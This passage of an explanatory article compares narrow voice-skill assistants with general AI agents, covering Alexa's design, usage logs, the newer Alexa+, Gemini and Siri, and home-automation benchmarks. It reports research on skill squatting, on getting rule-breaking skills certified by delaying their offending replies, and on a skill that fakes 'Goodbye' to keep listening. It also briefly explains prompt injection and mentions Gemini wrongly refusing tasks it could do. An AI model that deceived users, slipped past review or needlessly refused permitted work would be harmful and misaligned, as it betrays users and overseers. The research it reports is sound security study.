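# Should household and consumer assistants be general agents or bundles of narrow skills?

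## What separates a bundle of skills from a general agent?

A consumer assistant is software that carries out everyday requests for a person or household, such as setting timers, playing music, turning off lights and keeping a calendar, and more recently sending email and buying things. The first to reach a mass public were voice products, Apple's Siri, which came to the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon's Alexa, which launched with the Echo speaker in 2014. Both matched what a person said to one of a fixed set of functions that programmers had written. Since 2025 the companies have been rebuilding these products on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In September 2026, two new assistants launched that were built from the start to act across a person's accounts. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reported the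 launch of Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) date the launch of Dots to 29 September.

A narrow bundle is an assistant that can perform only a fixed list of separate functions, each defined in advance. A general agent is a language model that chooses its own sequence of actions, across many services, to handle requests that nobody planned for. Most products now on sale fall somewhere between the two, so the choice is a matter of degree, and the best design may well differ between setting a kitchen timer and making a bank transfer.

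### From wake word to scripted reply

A classic Alexa speaker listens for its wake word, "Alexa", and streams the audio that follows to Amazon's servers, where speech recognition turns it into text. Alexa matches the text to a voice skill, a small program that handles a fixed set of requests, and then to one intent, or category of request, within that skill. The training course *Understanding the interaction model* uses the example of a pizza skill with three intents, which are placing an order, cancelling it and checking its progress.

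Most requests also include details, which fill blanks called slots. Amazon's developer manual *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* describes a trip planner whose single intent has slots for the departure city, the destination and the travel date. When a user asks for a Friday trip from Seattle to Portland, Alexa fills in the two cities, converts "Friday" into a calendar date and sends the skill a short structured message containing the intent and the three values. The skill's code never has to interpret the sentence. It saves or looks up whatever it needs and returns text, which Alexa reads aloud.

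If a required slot is empty, Alexa asks for it using the developer's wording until it gets a valid value. The developer can also make Alexa read the details back and wait for the user to confirm them. But Amazon ties each conversation to a single intent, so it can't move to a different one, and a skill can have at most 250 intents.

The matching is a little looser than this suggests. Developers supply sample phrases for each intent, which the software treats as "hints", according to Amazon's *Best Practices for Sample Utterances and Custom Slot Type Values*, so a request worded slightly differently can still match the right intent. But a skill's usability depends on how closely its samples resemble what people actually say. Users also had to remember the skill's name and say it in a set formula, "Alexa, ask [skill] to [do something]". *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025),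 a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, acknowledges that this was "familiar but unnatural".

Although a bundle of skills is inflexible, someone can list everything it is able to do. A misheard request may trigger the wrong function, but only one on that list.

### The agent loop

A chatbot returns text, while an agent can also act because its makers have connected the model to tools. These are functions the model can call to read data or change something, such as searching a mailbox, sending a message or unlocking a door. In Ortutay's email example, a chatbot helps with the wording, while an agent can in theory read a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it without further help.

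The model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work together. The model starts with the user's request and a description of each available tool. It then either answers in text or calls a tool with arguments it chooses, such as the date to search for or the person to write to. The harness runs the call and adds the output to the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next step. The model then chooses again, and the loop ends when it replies to the user without calling another tool.

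A general agent chooses its sequence of tool calls as it works, which makes it flexible but also means nobody can list every sequence in advance. With ten tools, there are a million possible sequences of six calls, even before counting the possible inputs to each call. The emails and web pages the agent opens also go into the same running text as the user's instructions, which makes prompt injection possible, an attack that hides instructions in such material.

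### Moving the plumber

Consider an ordinary household request: "Move the plumber to Thursday and tell my partner."

Suppose first that the household has a classic voice assistant with a decent calendar skill, which has an intent for moving an event and slots for the event's name and new date. The sentence contains two requests, but the software has to match it to one intent, so it will probably either fail or drop the second request. If it picks the calendar intent, it fills the slots with "plumber" and Thursday's date, perhaps asks for a time, and replies that the event has moved. The user must then give a separate command to message the partner. Worse, the assistant hasn't told the plumber, who will still turn up on Tuesday even though the calendar now shows Thursday.

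The plumbing firm could fix this particular case by publishing a skill with its own rescheduling intent, or a programmer could join the calendar, the booking and the message into one function. But a bundle can only handle combinations that somebody thought of before a user asked for them, and people combine errands in more ways than anyone will write down.

A general agent with the right connections would search the calendar and find the appointment on Tuesday at ten. The entry has no phone number, so the agent searches the mailbox and finds the firm's booking confirmation. It then checks which hours are free on Thursday and contacts the firm, perhaps by email, through a booking page in a browser, or by telephone. Bell (2026), in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*, reported in November that Muse can phone to schedule appointments and will wait on hold, though only for paying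 subscribers. If the firm offers two o'clock, the agent changes the calendar entry, works out who "my partner" is from the contacts or earlier conversations, sends the message and reports back. If the firm has nothing until Friday, a sensible agent would check with the user.

To carry out this one-sentence request, the agent has read the mailbox and contacts, read and changed the calendar, used a browser or phone line on the user's behalf, and written to another person. If the booking page needs a login, it has also used a stored password. Dots gained that ability in December 2026, when OpenAI let them sign in to websites through a password manager, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

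Small product decisions affect how an agent carries out the task. According to OpenAI's October notes, dots can exchange text messages only with their own user, so a dot would have to tell the partner by email or through another connected app. Muse would wait for the user's approval before sending an email.

### Three things that "general" can mean

An assistant can be general in the requests it understands, the actions it can take, or how much it does without being asked. Companies can broaden each of these separately, and some have. The three are easy to confuse because Muse and Dots are broad in all of them.

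An assistant can understand a wider range of phrasing without being able to perform more actions. In Alexa+, the version of Alexa that Amazon announced in February 2025, outside developers expose their services through an API, a set of calls that other programs can make. The language model interprets what users say, which, according to All Things Distributed, spares developers that work. Users no longer need to use fixed phrases, but someone still has to define each action.

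Apple has kept a similar division in its rebuilt Siri. Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026) reported in June that developers can connect their apps to Siri only through App Intents, Apple's framework for declaring what an app can do. Lovejoy's *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (2026) reported in July that a test version could also draw information from other companies' apps. An assistant built this way can handle a wide range of requests. When the new Siri shipped in September, Christoffel's *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (2026) described a trial of 125 requests. Still, Siri may understand a rambling request but have no declared action to carry it out.

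An assistant's reach is hard to judge from the number of services it connects to. Amazon says Alexa+ works with tens of thousands of services and devices. It organises them into "experts", which its devices chief, Panos Panay, defined as groups of systems, capabilities, APIs and instructions (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI says Dots work with more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). On those counts Alexa+ has the longer reach. But every dot also has a cloud computer with a browser, which can open almost any website, even if the site's owner hasn't defined any actions for assistants. Muse has a browser too. Alexa+ is partly open in the same way. *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant* describes it going on the web to find and book a repair service for a broken appliance. Whether an assistant is limited to a fixed list of actions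 therefore probably matters more than how long the list is.

Initiative is what the assistant does without being asked. Alexa+ may advise a commuter to leave early because of traffic. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent that goes further, continuing to work after the user closes the app and making unprompted suggestions, for instance by turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

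Dots also show that a maker can restrict the tools an agent has for research it starts by itself. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that a dot can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. For research the user did not request, it has only read-only tools. According to TechSpot, a dot cannot send messages, change anything in the connected apps or control a browser during that research, and any follow-up action has to pass separate checks. If a dot noticed a clash with the plumber's appointment, it could not rebook it as part of the research, but it could then propose or attempt the change, subject to those checks. OpenAI gives the example of a dot that spotted an invoice its user had forgotten to send, prepared it, and sent it after he approved.

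The placements below are rough. Gemini for Home is Google's language-model successor to Google Assistant on home speakers.

| Assistant | Requests it understands | Actions it can reach | What it does unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Alexa | Phrases close to the developers' samples | Voice skills and paired devices | Little beyond alarms and routines the user set up |
| Alexa+ | Open-ended speech | A very long list of declared services, plus some web tasks | Occasional advice, such as leaving early |
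| Gemini for Home | Open-ended speech | Mainly paired devices and Google's own services | Mostly alerts and routines the user switched on |
| Siri with developer-declared actions | Open-ended speech and text | What Apple and app developers have declared | Little; it mostly waits for a request |
| Muse | Open-ended messages | Connected apps, the open web, phone calls | Suggestions and continuing work on the user's goals |
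| Dots | Open-ended messages | Thousands of apps, the open web, a cloud computer | Read-only research, with checks on any follow-up |

### Two meanings of "skill"

The word "skill" has changed its meaning, and the two senses are nearly opposite in whether a skill limits what an assistant can do. A voice skill is a boundary as well as an ability, so the trip planner can plan trips and nothing else. An agent skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts and connections to tools, that a general agent loads to learn how to do a task. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the host system puts the names and descriptions of the available skills into the model's context and the model decides which to load. The paper cites a count of more than 1.4 million such skills. Making one doesn't always require programming. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business*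 (2026) release notes for June describe a feature that lets a user demonstrate a workflow once and keep it as a reusable skill.

An agent skill for rescheduling the plumber might be a page of advice: look for the booking confirmation first, offer the firm two possible times, and change the calendar only after the firm agrees. An agent that loaded it would probably do the job better, but the page would not stop the agent from opening the user's bank account halfway through if it had a tool for that. Deleting the skill would not remove the agent's ability to reschedule plumbers, whereas a household that removes a voice skill loses that function. An assistant with hundreds of agent skills is therefore still a general agent, even if its settings page looks like a bundle of skills.

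### Agents with a fixed set of tools

A company can use a language model to build either a general agent or a narrow one. Hong and colleagues sort agents by the scope of the tasks they support. A general-purpose agent has broadly useful tools and takes on an open-ended set of tasks. Their examples include ChatGPT's agent mode, which can observe a screen and operate the keyboard and mouse, and OpenClaw, a personal assistant that edits files, runs commands and uses the internet. A domain-specific agent has a fixed scope and only the tools it needs for that scope. An airline's support agent may look up tickets and issue refunds, but it cannot browse the web or run arbitrary code. Both kinds run the same loop, so the model in the airline's agent still chooses the order of its calls, which a voice skill never does. But it chooses from a short list that an engineer can inspect and write rules for.

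Hong and colleagues argue for such agents with businesses in mind, where a single leaked database can do severe damage. They allow that individual users may accept some personal risk with an assistant like OpenClaw. This applies only partly to a household, because the person who connects the accounts may accept the risk, but a partner whose messages are in the same mailbox may never have been asked.

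By this test, Muse and Dots are general-purpose. Siri is closer to domain-specific, although its domain is whatever the installed apps declare. A household agent with only calendar and messaging tools would be strictly domain-specific. From one spoken sentence, it could move the calendar entry and message the partner, which is more than the classic voice skill could do, but it could not change the plumber's Tuesday visit.

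## What did a decade of narrow voice skills deliver?

Classic Alexa, a bundle of narrow skills, was available for about ten years before Alexa+ began to replace it in 2025. By then Alexa was in more than 600 million devices, according to *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant*.

The design worked well for small jobs. Switching on a lamp took one intent and one short message, so little could slow the reply, and the same command had the same effect every time. When the matching went wrong, the result was usually obvious and easy to reverse. In 2017 the fact-checking site Snopes asked an Alexa device to play dollhouse and get a dollhouse, and the device began shuffling songs by the band Bauhaus. Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, built a test skill named Loud and found that when Alexa mistook the name for "louder", it turned up the volume.

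Alexa's speech recognition was less predictable than its functions. Kumar and colleagues sent Alexa each of their recordings 50 times, and it did not always transcribe a recording the same way.

### Music, search and lights

Device logs are better evidence of use than surveys, which depend on what people remember. *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019), by Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan and his colleagues, draws on logs from 82 Alexa devices and 88 Google Home devices, and on interviews with another 19 users. ("IoT" is the Internet of Things, here meaning connected household devices such as lights and thermostats.) The Alexa logs held 193,665 commands from May 2015 to August 2017, and the Google Home logs held 65,499 from September 2016 to July 2017.

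The three largest categories of commands on both products were playing music, searching for information and controlling connected devices. Music ranked first on Alexa, and search ranked first on Google Home. Device control ranked third on both, at about 17% of Alexa commands and 10% of Google Home commands, according to Mozilla, whose researchers took part in the study. The three categories together must therefore have made up at least half of Alexa commands and at least 30% of Google Home commands, and probably much more. Timers, alarms, weather reports and jokes were less common.

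The logs came from 170 volunteers in the product's early years, so the exact shares may not hold for later owners. But surveys found much the same pattern of frequent use for a few purposes. In a 2019 survey of American owners by the trade publication Voicebot, more than 80% had tried asking questions, playing music and checking the weather. About two-thirds asked questions and streamed music at least monthly, and nearly 40% did so daily. In a survey of 1,019 owners by the analytics company Dashbot, reported by VentureBeat, nearly three-quarters used their device at least once a day and most were satisfied with it.

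About 11% of Alexa's log entries and 17% of Google Home's were failures, either requests the software did not understand or background talk it mistook for a command. The two companies logged errors differently, so the figures can't be used to rank the products. One man told the interviewers he had to say "turn the kitchen light off" because "turn the light off" did not work in his kitchen.

Some owners stopped using their smart speakers. Long and Chilton (2023), who interviewed users about why this happens, conclude that people expected a truly intelligent personal assistant and lost interest when they found the speaker wasn't one. The paper advises designers to aim for short commands and make clear to users that this is what the product is for. On that view, the marketing oversold a narrow design that was otherwise fine.

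### Why most third-party skills went unused

Amazon expected outside developers to widen what Alexa could do, and they wrote skills in huge numbers. Kumar and colleagues collected 25,150 skill names from the store in December 2017, and *SkillVet* (2021) analysed more than 199,000 third-party skills. Few seem to have found much of an audience. In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues counted 3,401 Alexa skills for children in July 2020, of which only 880 (about 26%) had any ratings or reviews. This is a rough measure of use, since many people use skills without reviewing them.

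Part of the trouble was that skills were hard to find. Users couldn't browse the store on a speaker, so they had to look through it on a phone or computer, then remember the skill's name and the set phrase for opening it. In April 2017 Amazon dropped the requirement to enable a skill before using it, but users still needed the name. Even the right name could open the wrong skill, because Amazon let several skills share a name and Alexa picked among them by popularity and other factors. Google required every name to sound different. The Dashbot survey found that owners of both companies' devices still had trouble discovering third-party apps.

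Skills also shared very little information with each other. Each ran on a server its developer controlled, so the dates a user gave to a travel skill did not carry over to a restaurant skill, and the user had to repeat them. GeekWire described the result as disjointed, because Alexa relied on different services and apps for different requests. For many errands, opening an app on the phone was easier.

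The built-in functions had none of these problems. People can set a ten-minute timer without remembering a brand name, and the assistant can run it without any information from the last request. This probably explains much of the concentration in the logs. Low use of the store is therefore weak evidence that people wanted only timers and music, because the design made everything else harder to reach.

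Developers had little reason to keep working on their skills. *SkillVet* describes a store that grew quickly "without a clear business model". Cheng and colleagues tried 755 of the children's skills and found that 34 did not work.

### What Alexa cost Amazon

Amazon sold Echo speakers at or below cost, expecting to earn the money back when people shopped by voice, but customers mostly used them to set alarms and check the weather. In July 2024 a Wall Street Journal article, syndicated by Kanebridge News as *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, quoted a former senior employee who worried that the company had hired 10,000 people and "built a smart timer". The article also reported, from internal documents, that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, including more than $5 billion in 2018 and more than $6 billion in 2019.

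Those losses, often attributed to Alexa alone, cover the whole devices business, including Kindle readers, Fire TV sticks, video doorbells and a home robot that cost over $1 billion to develop. Kindle and the Ring doorbells made money, so the rest of the business must have lost more than the total, but the documents do not show how much of that loss came from Alexa. *Amazon is on pace to lose $10 billion this year from Alexa*, by Nguyen and Kim, also included other devices in its projection for 2022.

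Voice shopping disappointed. *Alexa, why is your department shrinking?* (Carpenter, 2022) cites a 2020 survey in which 2% of respondents said they regularly shopped by voice and 63% had no interest in it. Amazon told the Journal that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but declined to say how often or how much they bought. Both findings can be true if most of those owners tried it only once.

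Households that got a reliable kitchen timer and music player for the price of a cheap speaker were still well served by the narrow design. But Amazon sold the speakers at a loss, which gave it a strong reason to want an assistant that could do more.

### Impostor skills and weak checks

A fixed list of functions did not guarantee that Alexa was safe. Outside developers had written most of the functions, and a user could open the wrong one without knowing it.

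Kumar and colleagues studied how an attacker might exploit Alexa's errors in recognising speech. They had Alexa transcribe recordings of 188 single words by 60 American speakers, ten from each of six dialect regions, and it got 68.9% right. Isolated words are harder to recognise than whole commands because the software has no context, so the test probably overstates the errors an owner would meet. For an attacker, though, the consistency of the errors matters more than their number. Alexa got 24 of the words wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way, such as turning "coal" into "call". An attacker could therefore publish a skill called Call to catch people who ask for one called Coal, which Kumar and colleagues call skill squatting.

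To test the attack, the researchers identified errors Alexa predictably made with half of the speakers and tried them on the other half, using 27 pairs of skills. Alexa opened the wrong skill at least once for 25 of the pairs, though a request for Main went to Maine only 3% of the time. For 18 of the pairs it opened the wrong skill in more than half of the attempts, and for three it did so every time. Some errors affected mainly men, mainly women or mainly people from one region, so an attacker could choose whom to target.

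The researchers did all this in a private developer environment. In the public store they found 381 pairs of skills with names that Alexa might confuse, but no clear evidence that anyone had chosen a confusing name on purpose. In one case that appears accidental, a customer who wanted facts about the band Phish from a skill called Phish Geek complained of hearing that some fish have fangs, apparently because Alexa had opened Fish Geek.

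Users had few clues that this had happened. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019) points out that the coloured light on an Echo shows the device's state but not which skill is talking or whether Amazon wrote it. Researchers developed defences, including one that Hooda, Wallace and colleagues tested in *SkillFence* (2022) with data from 116 people. It protected about 91% of the skills a user would need, but wrongly accepted about 20% of what it should have refused.

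Amazon and Google checked skills before publishing them. Cheng and colleagues spent 15 months testing those checks with skills designed to break one of 55 rules, for example by collecting personal details from children. Amazon certified all 234 skills they submitted, 193 at the first attempt. Google certified 148 of 381, or 39%, but only 24% of those for children.

Rejected skills were easy to get approved. The researchers added a counter to the 41 skills that Amazon had turned down, so that the offending reply came only after, for example, the fifth session. Amazon then passed 38 of them on the second submission and the other three later. This worked because certification usually involved fewer than three spoken replies and Amazon could not inspect the code, which was kept on the developer's side. Developers could also change that code after approval without another review. Amazon even approved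 a children's story skill that asked for the child's full name, although the researchers could see that someone or something on Amazon's side had entered full names during testing.

Some of the broken rules were fairly harmless, such as a ban on using trademarked logos, and the researchers classed 29 of the 55 as high-risk. Violations were also much rarer among the skills already in the store. Of the 755 children's skills they tried, 31 broke a rule, and they had picked skills with low ratings or a privacy policy because those seemed likeliest to offend. Amazon told them that it had since added checks. The tests show how easily a bad skill could get in, which is a different matter from how many did. (General agents face their own version of this problem with the packages they load.)

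Once open, a bad skill was still fairly confined. It could not read the user's email or operate another skill. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022) explains that Amazon passed on only keywords from the text of a command, not the recording. So unless the user had granted it further permissions, a skill mostly had to get information from what people told it. It could ask for the information, as the children's story skill did, or use deception. Cheng and colleagues describe an attack from earlier research in which a skill says "Goodbye" but keeps the session open and continues to receive what the user says.

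The limits on a skill did not protect data after it left Amazon's servers. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* says that neither users nor Amazon could see or control how outside developers processed, shared or sold the data. *SkillVet* compared the permissions that skills requested with their privacy policies and found that 43% did not fully disclose what they did with data. Some skills bypassed Alexa's permission system by requesting personal details on an outside website when the user linked an account.

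### A dollhouse, a recording and a penny

The best-known story of a voice assistant spending money by mistake is not well established. In January 2017 news outlets reported that a six-year-old in Texas had ordered four pounds of cookies and a dollhouse costing about $160 through her parents' device. A San Diego television presenter then repeated the story on air, saying "Alexa", and viewers complained that their speakers had responded. Fortune (2017) reported an "inadvertent shopping spree", but ABC7 Chicago's *News report on accidental Amazon Alexa order sets off viewer devices* (2017) said more cautiously that the devices had tried to place orders.

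Snopes could not confirm that any orders had followed the broadcast, and could not reproduce the girl's order either. Amazon told the site that a voice purchase required a spoken "yes", and in Snopes's tests Alexa always gave a price and waited for an answer. This kind of pause, in which the assistant asks the user to approve a specific action, is called a confirmation, and it probably prevented most of the damage. Confirmations are easy to place in a narrow design because buying something is one known function, and the designer can put the question just before it. But by default anyone in the room, including a six-year-old, could say yes. Households that wanted more protection had to set a code or turn voice purchasing off.

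Confining a mistake to one function helps less when that function can do harm by itself. Cheng and colleagues mention a family in Portland who discovered that Alexa had recorded their private conversations and sent the audio to one of their contacts. Sending a recording is a very narrow function, but the family could not undo the disclosure.

In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge. According to Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet*, Alexa suggested one it had found on the web, which was to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, posted the reply on Twitter. The Daily Beast reported that Amazon had told the BBC it would stop Alexa from recommending the challenge again, and TechRadar's *Alexa told a child to try a dangerous stunt* says the company quickly removed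 the result.

The girl asked for something to do, Alexa searched the web, and the search returned a page that matched, with no impostor skill or misheard word involved. Alexa's fixed list of functions kept it from doing anything dangerous in the house itself, but did not limit what it might read aloud to a child who could do something dangerous. The answer was untrusted content, text the user had not written and Amazon had not checked. Amazon could block a bad answer once it knew about it, but it could not list every dangerous page in advance the way it could list Alexa's functions. Search was also one of the three most common uses of these assistants.

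## What changed when home speakers were rebuilt on language models?

Alexa+, Gemini for Home and the rebuilt Siri are hybrids. A language model interprets the user's request, but the assistant still acts mostly through a list of declared functions. Alexa+ goes furthest beyond this list. Amazon built it to operate websites too, because many companies have no suitable API.

The three products are at different stages. Amazon began rolling out Alexa+ in March 2025. Gizmodo's *New Voice Assistants Are Officially a Whiff (for Now)* reported in early 2026 that anyone with a compatible Echo speaker could switch to it. Prime subscribers in North America and the UK now have access, according to the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group.

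Gemini for Home entered early access in October 2025 and was still there in late November 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*). Google will retire the old Assistant from home devices in August 2027. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, early access covers 20 countries. When a home switches, everyone in it gets the new assistant, and nobody can switch back.

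Apple released its new Siri, called Siri AI, with iOS 27, which was due on September 14 according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). Apple planned to start with a waitlisted beta in English and to leave out China, according to TechCabal's *All Apple Intelligence features you should expect in iOS 27*. In June, Apple (2026) said it would also keep Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the European Union, and blamed regulators.

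### How a request reaches a function

In a conference talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Amazon staff explained how Alexa+ handles a request. Their example came from Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa AI. Someone feeds his dog while the family is at work, and he asked Alexa+ to let him know if the dog had not been fed by noon.

The model first has to choose one of Amazon's "experts", and reminders, notifications and the calendar are all plausible here. It then picks one of that expert's functions and fills in the parameters, such as when to check, how often, whom to notify and what the message should say. Luu Tran, one of the engineers, thought choosing the expert was probably the hardest and most important step, because later steps can rarely make up for a wrong choice.

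This is still recognisably the old scheme of intents and slots, but a language model now does the matching. The main gain is that the model can make several calls in a row. In Amazon's example, Alexa+ books a restaurant table and then texts the plan to a friend.

Alexa+ also has to choose which model handles the request. The candidates include Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Alexa chief Daniel Rausch told the Association for Advancing Automation that the product uses more than 70 models.

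Siri divides the work in a similar way. MacRumors describes a "system orchestrator" that connects Apple's models to an index of the user's data and to a toolbox of app functions. That toolbox presumably contains the actions developers declare through App Intents. The phone handles simple requests and sends harder ones to Apple's servers. TechCabal reports that a Gemini-powered model handles the most demanding ones.

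Google's release notes contain less about the routing, but they show that automations work from a defined list of actions. In January 2026, Google added arming a security system to the actions a home automation can perform, noting "no disarm yet" (Google, 2026). An automation still could not disarm the system, however the user worded the request.

### Why a language model can be worse at a timer

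Classic Alexa was quick and consistent at small jobs such as timers. A language model is slower because it writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and less predictable because it usually picks each token at random according to its probability.

The delay was a serious problem for Amazon, because people expect a spoken reply within a second or two and a light to come on even sooner. In the talk Kazuya transcribed, Tran said that generating a token took orders of magnitude longer than reading one. Models are often more accurate when they write out their reasoning first, but this added so many tokens that Amazon advises against leaving it on in a live system. Amazon saved the most time by calling the model less often. To do this, engineers merged several small functions into one larger one, which in effect moved some of the planning from the model back into ordinary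 code.

Amazon also has a small, fast model predict what the user wants while a larger one processes the same request. Alexa+ calls a function based on the small model's prediction and discards the result if the larger model's output doesn't match. This saves time when the two match, but engineers can allow it only for functions that are harmless to call by mistake or easy to undo. They can sort functions this way because they know in advance what each one does.

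Inconsistent results are harder to fix. Engineers can make a model choose the most likely token every time, but that choice still depends on the rest of the prompt, including the earlier conversation. Tran's team found that including a list of the household's lights in the prompt improved lighting commands but made music commands worse. Adding an example for each bug helped at first, then lowered accuracy as the examples accumulated and began to conflict. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon. Tuning the system to be more consistent made it more robotic, and the team had to relax the tuning to recover some of Alexa's personality.

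A model can also invent a parameter. If a user says "it looks dark in here", the model might try to turn on a light that the home does not have. Tran gave the example of a model that acts as if a home with five speakers had 67 and tries to play music on one that does not exist. Ordinary software can block such commands by checking whether the device exists, but the user's music still does not play.

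Small error rates add up across the steps. Suppose a model chooses the right expert 99% of the time, and does equally well at choosing the function, identifying the parameters and filling in their values. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole command right about 96% of the time (0.99⁴), which would be impressive for planning a holiday but irritating for switching on a light.

### Early reviews and later fixes

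The first reviews fit this account fairly well. Kevin Roose of the New York Times found Alexa+ "noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks", according to 9to5Mac's *Amazon’s rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple’s slow pace with next-gen Siri*. Alexa+ ignored a request to cancel an alarm, for example, though its conversation was more fluent. Gizmodo's reviewer used Gemini for Home for a couple of months and found it took "quite a bit longer" than its predecessor to process commands and wasn't reliably more accurate.

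The most detailed account, Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025), is more favourable. In it, Dan Wroclawski describes using Alexa+ from October 2025 in a home with more than 70 connected devices. He could ask for "the light over the sink" without remembering its exact name. When he said the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan. It accepted several commands in one sentence, and it almost always understood his five-year-old son. The old Alexa had regularly failed when the boy paused or repeated words.

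Alexa+ also made mistakes that a competent human assistant would be unlikely to make. It booked a restaurant without trouble, but when Wroclawski tried to order an Uber, it got both the pick-up and destination addresses wrong, even though it gave his home address correctly when he asked. For weeks it did not recognise a motorised kitchen curtain he had added to the Alexa app, which the old Siri operated flawlessly. It recalled his mother's apple pie recipe perfectly, but two weeks later it failed to identify the recipe until he prompted it further.

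Google's 2026 release notes list fixes to basic speaker functions that should already have worked. In March, Google fixed recurring alarms and the snooze command. It also changed "turn off all lights" to affect only the home the user is in, for people with more than one home. In May, it fixed a fault that confused a.m. and p.m. when setting alarms, and reduced how often Gemini wrongly said it could not play music or control lights.

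Speed has improved too. In March, Google announced that it had cut the delay for common smart-home commands by up to 40%, and in April it announced a further saving of up to 1.5 seconds for lights and plugs. CE Pro's *Google Gemini Update Highlights the Challenges LLMs Can Face in Smart Homes* notes that there is no exact figure for the original delays. Still, a saving of 1.5 seconds means that some commands had been taking longer than that.

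Complaints continued into the summer, when TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’* reported users' anger about features that were still missing or broken. By November, however, *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) found owners on Reddit pleasantly surprised, and one said their devices had gone "from unusable to usable". A colleague of Steele's agreed that timers and lights had become much faster. Two days later, Keverenge reported that the speed improvements had reached all early-access users. Google had also fixed a bug that made Gemini lose track of which lights it had just turned off, and another that made it reply that nothing was playing when someone asked it to stop the music.

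All of this evidence is anecdotal, and the old assistants were changing too. Google removed features from Assistant in 2024 and 2025, and some owners suspect it made Assistant worse to encourage people to switch. Wroclawski had also found the old Alexa less reliable than it used to be. Some of the praise for the new products may reflect how far the old ones had declined. Even so, it is fairly clear from the reports that Gemini for Home was at first worse than Assistant at switching lights and has since closed much of the gap.

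### Three tests in simulated homes

Benchmarks allow a more controlled comparison, but the three main ones compare language models with each other, not with the fixed parsers those models replaced.

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell valid commands from invalid ones, such as a request for a device the home does not have. The dataset has about 170,000 items, according to *SMH-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark, and includes commands for one device and for several at once. The researchers evaluated 13 models and tried to improve them by retrieving relevant information, adding worked examples to the prompt, and training them further. The commands are all in English and ignore differences between device brands.

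HomeBench checks commands against a home that does not change. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a simulator in which turning on an air conditioner gradually changes the temperature, and time can run faster than normal. The simulated devices follow Matter, the industry standard for connecting home devices. The benchmark's 600 episodes cover questions about the home, unstated wishes, direct commands and scheduled actions, and each category includes requests that cannot be carried out. Scheduling was the hardest category for the 18 agents tested, and neither further training nor a different agent framework solved it.

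*SMH-Bench*, from researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes ranging from small flats to a house with 31 rooms and 135 devices. A model passes a control task only if it puts the right devices in the right state and changes nothing else. The benchmark was run on 13 models in two settings. In the first, each model received a summary of the whole home and had to answer in a single step. In the second, it started with little more than a list of rooms and devices and had to use tools to find out the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score in both.

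| Task in *SMH-Bench* | Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a summary | Gemini 3.1 Pro, using tools |
|---|---|---|
| Single direct command | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| Several devices or conditions | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| Vague request | 72.7% | 92.0% |
| Scheduled or triggered action | 70.7% | 64.0% |
| Follow-up in a conversation | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Remembered preference | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| Question about the home | 94.0% | 88.0% |

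Tools helped most with vague requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on them rose from 61.3% to 91.3%, because it could check the state of the home and ask the user a question if the request was still unclear. For the best models, ambiguity is mainly a weakness when they cannot check the home, though the paper's abstract lists it among the models' weaknesses. Commands for several devices also went fairly well, although all the models did worse in larger homes.

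No model passed more than 71% of the scheduling tasks in either version of the test, and GPT-5.4 fell from 65.3% to 49.3% when it had to use tools. The researchers attribute losses of this kind to errors that build up over several steps, much as Tran described. Scheduling also leaves little room for error, because a rule has to fire at exactly the right times, or in exactly the right conditions, and then do the right thing.

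Impossible requests are harder to judge. When DeepSeek V3.2 had only the summary, it tended to act when it should have asked for more information. Amazon's engineers saw models try to control lights that did not exist, while Google had to stop Gemini from refusing tasks it could do. Making a model more cautious reduces mistaken actions but risks more needless refusals.

The score for direct commands may matter most to a household. At 94%, someone who gives 20 commands a day would see about one failure daily. The test deliberately includes slangy and garbled wording, so failures should be rarer in real use, and newer models probably score higher. But Google moved Gemini for Home to Gemini 3.1 in May 2026, so the tested models are closely related to one that people have used at home. Gemini 3.1 Flash, the smaller and usually faster version, scored 86.7% on direct commands with tools.

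### Fixed code for the routine commands

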